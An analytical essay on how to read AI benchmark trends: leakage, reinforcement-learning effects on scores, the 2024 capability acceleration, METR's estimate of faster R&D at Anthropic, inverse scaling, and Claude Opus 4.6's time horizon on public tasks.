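Suppose four successive models each solve 60% of the questions whose answers they haven't memorized, but they have memorized 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the answers. Their scores would be 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%, which is a straight line, even though their ability hasn't improved.

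Leakage can be hard to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several routes besides direct copying. A search for matching text misses paraphrased questions, and developers may train on datasets that others derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak without any test data in training, if developers repeatedly query the same hidden test and keep the changes that raise the score.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a careful search for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. Such a search covers only the tasks that researchers are adding, so it can't rule out leaks in text the model saw earlier.

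OpenAI said it abandoned SWE-bench Verified because solutions had leaked into training and some of the tests were faulty. Model announcements had routinely included its scores, so part of the smooth rise in coding scores over the 18 months before the retirement may reflect leakage. We can't tell from the retirement how large that part is.

### Tasks that a program can grade

A program that grades answers can provide the reward that reinforcement learning needs. Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can therefore become training material. Programs grade METR's tasks and most benchmarks. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than those AI companies use for training, which Kwa considers hard. Agents' measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic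 tests.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning. Three of its pairs show how much the effects can differ (scores in percent):

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 84 → 91 | 8 → 77 | 46 → 80 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75 → 85 | 81 → 92 | 77 → 89 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 26 → 24 | 40 → 36 | 27 → 3 |
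| Legal tasks (LegalBench) | 59 → 62 | 55 → 53 | 61 → 34 |
| Financial tasks (FinBen) | 52 → 58 | 62 → 52 | 32 → 18 |
| True or false, about tables (TabFact) | 67 → 71 | 65 → 69 | 64 → 7 |

Mathematics improves in all three pairs, while the other subjects rise slightly, fall slightly or collapse. A chart of mathematics scores alone would show only the improvement.

Some of these changes are probably not changes in ability. Model C's 7% on true-or-false questions is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had most likely stopped giving answers in a form that the marking program could read. Model B's score on competition mathematics rose from 8% to 77% after the training, but it had already scored 81% on school mathematics before it, so part of the rise may come from learning how to present an answer.

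If developers spend more on reinforcement learning for each new model, trends on gradable tasks may depend on how fast that spending grows. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

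### Targeted training that produces real ability

Scores can still be informative when developers have trained for them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage because they really could run faster there. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

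An improvement is better evidence of real capability if it persists under changes that shouldn't matter and extends to related tasks. *Skill2Env* (2026) reports that a model trained on synthetic tasks for AI agents improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, under all four software setups tried. If the model had only learned the quirks of one setup, it should have improved under that one alone.

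*DSGym* (2026) reports that a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on general data analysis, also improved on a scientific benchmark outside its training material. When the researchers removed shortcuts that let models answer without doing the analysis, its scores fell less than those of other small models. Both results suggest that the training taught skills as well as test technique, though only within fairly similar kinds of computer work.

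Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to make meaningful benchmarks. A benchmark can remain meaningful despite a lot of targeted training if its tasks closely resemble the work people want done, because getting better at the test then means getting better at the work.

### Four checks

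Evaluators should settle the tasks, marking rules and formula before new models arrive, keep them fixed, and run every model on all the tasks. When they have to change the tasks, they can run old and new models on both sets. METR did this in January 2026, and the long-run doubling time didn't change. But METR reused the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new fit, so the earliest parts of the two trend lines were bound to agree.

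**The chart should show every model and state how many there are.** Record-holders can have a different colour. In the example without progress, the average stays at zero while the record climbs. Averages of real scores can mislead too, for instance when developers start releasing many small, cheap models, so it helps to compare models of similar size or price.

**Fresh private tasks can help detect leakage.** If a model does worse on new tasks than on public ones, it may have seen the public ones in training, or the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model that predates both sets can help separate these explanations. Suppose an old model scores 40% on the public tasks and 38% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 60%. The old model's drop suggests that the new tasks are about 2 points harder, which leaves about 18 points of the recent model's drop unexplained. Leakage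 is the obvious explanation, but training on the public test's format could have the same effect.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests didn't resist saturation better than public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation also doesn't show whether keeping a test private prevents contamination, because models can reach the top of an uncontaminated test by getting better at the tasks in it.

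The most thorough way to **prepare the models equally** is to give them all the same extra training, but this requires suitable data, access to the models and, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, a lot of training. Outsiders often can't do this with commercial models, but they can give every model the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, and check whether a model's lead remains when the question format changes.

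Leaderboards could make much of this easier to check. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants each leaderboard to publish an audit trail covering leakage checks, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the questions.

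## Reading trend breaks, inverse scaling and sudden jumps

Growing budgets, better training methods and a well-chosen series of tests can all produce a steady trend, so it is hard to infer the cause from the trend alone. A departure from the trend is more informative because it has a date, a size and a list of tests on which it appears, and each possible cause would produce a different combination of these. Similarly, Regnault learned more about mercury thermometers from the difference of a few degrees between those made with two kinds of glass than from the smoothness of either set of readings.

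### Changes in the systems, the test or the sample

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a trend's slope or level. It can come from three places:

| What changed | What we should then see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The systems | The break also appears on tasks written before it, most strongly in the skills that new training targeted | Run old and new models on one fixed set of old tasks |
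| The test | The break comes with new tasks or marking rules, or at a particular score level, whichever models are involved | Retest old models on the new tasks, and refit without those tasks |
| The sample of models | The break weakens among models from one developer, or of one size | Refit within developers and within sizes |

A trend can break because the mix of companies in a sample changes, as AI revenues show. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another grows tenfold, and the second starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows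 4.2-fold, 5.1-fold and 6.6-fold in successive years, although neither company has sped up. A chart of record scores can steepen for the same reason when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

The second row of the table includes score levels because the scale itself can produce a bend in a trend. A monotone rescaling can straighten any bend in a rising trend, so the claim that progress sped up always assumes that equal score differences represent equal gains in capability. If the bend appears because the scale stretches differences above a certain score, models that reach that score two years later should show the same bend two years later. If it appears because training methods changed, it should occur on the same date whatever the models' scores.

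### The 2024 acceleration

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimated these rates from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024.

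For the index, Epoch AI kept only the 17 models that set a record and fitted two straight lines that had to meet, trying 5,000 meeting dates. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison has to penalize the bent line for its extra constants. After that penalty, the data still favoured the bent line by a factor of 5.7. Someone who initially thought a bent line was four times less likely than a straight one would now give it a probability of about 59%. That figure is slightly too high, because the penalty treats the date as a single constant, and trying thousands of dates gives a bent line many chances to fit noise.

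The size and date of the break are also uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. This first analysis didn't consider the possibility that growth accelerated smoothly, without a break.

Epoch AI filled that gap in April 2026 by comparing eight curves on four metrics. The curves were a straight line, a bent line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. For each metric, Epoch AI fitted the curves to earlier models and measured how well they predicted the next six months.

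Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on three metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the smooth curves also predicted well, so the test is stronger evidence of an acceleration than of any particular curve shape.

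The fourth metric came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is little data for finding a break.

A changing sample probably isn't the explanation. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again with daily values so that frequent releases wouldn't look like fast progress. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

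### Reconciling April with September

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting bend. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration, because the fit uses two lines that have to meet. Such a fit can't represent a sudden jump, so it places the bend before the jump.

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. On the day o1-preview came out, the first line was already about 4.7 points above the second. Extended backwards, the two lines meet

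$$\frac{4.7}{14-6} \approx 0.6 \text{ years}$$

earlier, in about February 2024. A jump in September could therefore easily produce a bend in April.

The scores of the non-reasoning models are more of a problem. Their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the next twelve months. So progress seems to have sped up among models that didn't reason at length as well. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% range from 120.8 to 130.1, but even at the bottom of that range the first year's gain would be about half the second's. GPT-4 may have been far above the trend when it came out, which would make the flat year the anomaly. Or the speed-up may have a broader cause than long reasoning. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of computation while answering arrived over the same few months.

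### The case for a shared artifact

The ECI and time-horizon trends bent at around the same time, but they may not confirm each other independently. A critic of both measures has argued that they may share a flaw, because the newer or harder tests in each have higher discrimination, meaning that success on them rises more steeply with ability.

For the ECI, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the estimated discrimination of older ones. This needn't cause a false acceleration. If a new test separates models twice as sharply and the statistical model estimates that correctly, it divides the gains by two and the trend stays straight. But the ECI's fit includes a penalty that pulls the estimates together, and without it the ratio is about 2. If 2 is right and the fit uses 1.5, steady progress will appear to speed up by a factor of

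$$\frac{2}{1.5} \approx 1.33.$$

That is a sizable error, though well short of the 1.85 that Epoch AI found.

A change in what the benchmarks cover could account for more. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Suppose that general knowledge improves by a steady 5 points a year and reasoning by a steady 15. An index that weights them at 80% and 20% rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 13, which is 1.86 times as fast. Defenders of the index can fairly reply that harder work depends more on reasoning, so the new weights may follow the capability people care about. But their claim would then be that the skills now tested were always improving faster, not that AI sped up.

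METR's task set combines very short single actions with longer projects. A long task is roughly a chain of short ones, so small gains in reliability produce large gains in the success rate, as they do when long answers are scored by exact match. The critic argues that the trend bends upwards where the best systems have solved the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones.

However, the timing doesn't fit. The short tasks make up a little over a quarter of the set. In the data Epoch AI used, GPT-3.5 averaged 21% and GPT-4 averaged 36%, so the best systems crossed the join between the short and longer tasks in about March 2023. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in time horizons to October 2024, about a year and a half later.

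Open-weight models offer a rough check on the ECI. The best of them passed 128 points in July 2024, some months after the leading closed models. If the scale were stretched above 128, their progress should have appeared to speed up after that point. There is no sign of a speed-up in Epoch AI's September data, where they gained about 13.7 points a year between LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1-405B, and about 13.3 a year from there to Kimi K2 Thinking. However, the early scores are imprecise, and open developers may have been catching up in 2023, which would hide a speed-up.

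WeirdML can't settle the dispute, because each side can explain its results. It is a single test, so its discrimination didn't change when new benchmarks arrived. Developers also hadn't trained for it, and its record is short.

### The reanalysis that would decide it

The best evidence would come from one fixed set of tasks, written before 2024, with results for each question. The set would need to include some tasks that 2022 models could solve and some that 2026 models still fail. If the bend appeared in those results, newer tests couldn't be the cause. Few such sets exist, because a test that separates weak models well is usually too easy for strong ones. Epoch AI says the main limit on its own analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases.

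A simulation would be the next best thing, and anyone with the ECI's data could run one. They would create artificial models that improve at a constant rate, simulate their scores on the real benchmarks using the unpenalized discriminations, and delete the scores that are missing in the real data. Repeating this many times and fitting the ECI to each result would show how often steady progress produces a speed-up of 1.85 times. If it often does, we can learn little about AI from the bend, but if it almost never does, the artifact is too weak to explain the bend.

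Refitting with other link functions is also worthwhile. If the bend vanished under an equally good link function, that would be strong evidence against a real acceleration. A bend that survived would be only weak evidence for acceleration, because each refit would still assume that all benchmarks share one shape.

On current evidence, a real change in training is the most likely main cause of the 2024 break. The size of the break is very uncertain, and the evidence for it is strongest in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest.

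### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after the first break, so this would roughly double a rate that was already high. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

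Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment that ran from August 12 to October 29. It drew on about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

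The index mostly uses tests that outsiders can't see. The online reference page *Epoch AI* says it draws on about 300 models, mainly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mainly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't comparable point for point. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the newer internal benchmarks distinguish more sharply between models, which is also the most important question about the 2024 break.

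The estimated speed-up also depends on the choice of models, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's caution that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the estimate.

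In Epoch AI's public scores, a small shift in where we divide the period can change such a ratio noticeably. The record rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. If we instead divide the period at Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six weeks after GPT-5 Pro, the ratio is only 1.2. Epoch AI describes the trend over the whole period as a straight line.

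Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off step at Claude Mythos, with the same slope before and after. Unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's April 2026 figures had been consistent with a step. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only 1 point above the line. A larger model could produce such a step without any lasting change in the speed of progress.

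Including unreleased models in a chart can create a false speed-up if they are dated by completion and older models by release. For example, if a developer finishes each model three months before releasing it, the last twelve months on the chart will contain fifteen months of progress, making progress look 25% faster than it was. Dating every model in the same way removes the error.

METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to EconoTimes, it had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It gave little weight to informal staff polls, in which some estimates were as high as 12 times.

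Anthropic could remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival companies could use the details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore check only part of the argument from the index and have to rely on METR's judgment for the rest.

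How this break is interpreted has practical consequences. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Scores that fall as models grow

Inverse scaling means that scores get worse as models or their compute grow. In 2022 a group of researchers offered prizes for tasks that showed it. Ian McKenzie and colleagues described the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) and sorted the causes into four types:

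| Cause | Example | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A strong memory overrides the instruction | Redefine π as 462 and give its first digit | 3 |
| The model imitates a common human mistake | Judge whether a valid but unintuitive deduction is valid | "No" |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | Answer a multiple-choice question containing "not" | The answer to the question without "not" |
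| The worked examples suggest a false rule | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won | Judging by whether the bet won |

Larger models did worse on these tasks because they had become better at something else, such as remembering π or spotting a pattern in the examples.

Many of the declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei, who had led the early work on emergent abilities, and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four tasks. On six they fell and then recovered, and on one they rose throughout.

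Two abilities that both improve steadily can produce this U-shape. Take questions with two options. Let $T$ be the chance that a model does the real task, and $D$ the chance that it does the distracting task if it fails at the real one. A model that does neither guesses, so its expected score is

$$S = T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-T)(1-D).$$

| Model | Distracting task ($D$) | Real task ($T$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
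| Small | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| Large | 95% | 80% | 81% |

Someone who had tested only the first two models would have forecast a very low score for the third. Even if the decline had been perfectly smooth, it would have been wrong to read the score as a measure of one ability, because most item response models assume that the chance of success never falls as ability rises.

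### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

More recently, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presented tasks on which models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer before answering. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude models grew more distracted by such details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too much on similarities to familiar problems.

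In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, some models shifted from hours of study, the sensible predictor, towards less informative ones. Worked examples largely corrected this.

Soumya Ghosal and colleagues, in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), repeatedly prompted models to keep thinking and found that accuracy rose at first, then fell. They argue that extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which helps at first because more of them are correct, but later hurts because they scatter too widely. With the same amount of computation, making several shorter attempts and taking a vote gave better accuracy.

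A falling score can have at least three explanations, and each suggests its own experiment:

- *The test is flawed.* The answer key may be wrong, or a length limit may cut off long answers before the model reaches its conclusion. Correcting the key or raising the limit should then remove the decline. In the reinforcement-learning comparison in the last section, a model that scored 7% on true-or-false questions had probably stopped answering in a readable form.
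- *The weakness is real.* The decline should then persist when researchers reword the questions, and it should appear in ordinary use. Larger models' tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer may be a case of this.
- *A second ability is interfering.* Removing the distraction should then restore the score, while a separate test of the distracting skill should show improvement.

The last two can both be true. If a model misreads "not" because it is good at ordinary questions, someone who relies on it will still get wrong answers. The difference matters mostly for forecasting, since interference may disappear in a larger model once the real task becomes easy enough for it.

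### Claude Opus 4.6 and the public tasks

A sudden jump by one model gives us less data than a trend break, but we can sometimes trace it to individual tasks. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. In a METR note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry recalculated it without the publicly available tasks, and it fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, some of them upwards.

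About 15% of the tasks are public. They include all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take people many hours. These are the public tasks that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, hadn't already solved every time:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research question | 0% | 0% |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
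| RE-Bench: code for running a model on programming problems | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench material. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, and simple checks can miss paraphrased solutions, so contamination remains possible, though there is no positive evidence for it.

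A real gain in one kind of work fits the table better. In RE-Bench tasks, a model has to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 also did especially well on other optimization tasks that Anthropic reported. Finding a formula that fits data is a similar problem. The score on the local research question, which is a different kind of problem, stayed at zero. If this explanation is right, the high scores are legitimate, but a narrow skill has a large effect on the horizon.

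It has that influence because there are so few long tasks, and Barry suspects that this is most of the explanation. The lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is well within the original 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Part of the fall comes from the way METR fits the curve. METR normally lets each model have its own slope, so removing tasks changes both the slope and the horizon. With one slope for every model, Barry's figures imply a fall from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 45 minutes, or 31%. Most of the fall therefore comes from removing the tasks.

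Leaving out the public tasks also makes the model look much less exceptional. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, we would expect the horizon to grow by a factor of

$$2^{73/131} \approx 1.5.$$

The horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4 on all the tasks, but by about 1.5 on the private tasks if Opus 4.5's horizon, like that of most models, hardly changed. A few public tasks may have made an ordinary step along the trend look like a sudden jump.

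Two more tests could distinguish between the explanations. METR could remove random groups of private tasks with similar lengths and see how often the horizon falls by 40%. If it often does, the public tasks need no special explanation. Testing models on new, unpublished optimization tasks would then separate skill from contamination, because a skilled model should do about as well on them as on RE-Bench.

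### A procedure for reading a departure

1. Find out whether the departure is larger than the uncertainty, including the uncertainty from choosing its date. Move the dividing point by one model and recalculate.
2. Separate a jump from a change in slope. A jump followed by the old slope suggests a single cause, such as a larger model.
3. Refit within one developer and one size range, dating all models in the same way. If the departure disappears, the sample caused it.
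4. Refit on tasks that existed before the departure, then on private tasks alone. If it disappears, look at the individual tasks responsible.
5. See whether models that reach the same score later depart at the same score or on the same date. The first points to the scale and the second to training.
6. If scores fall, correct any marking faults and remove likely distractions before concluding that an ability has got worse.
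7. If more than one cause survives, report the departure with all of them, and name the experiment that would tell them apart.
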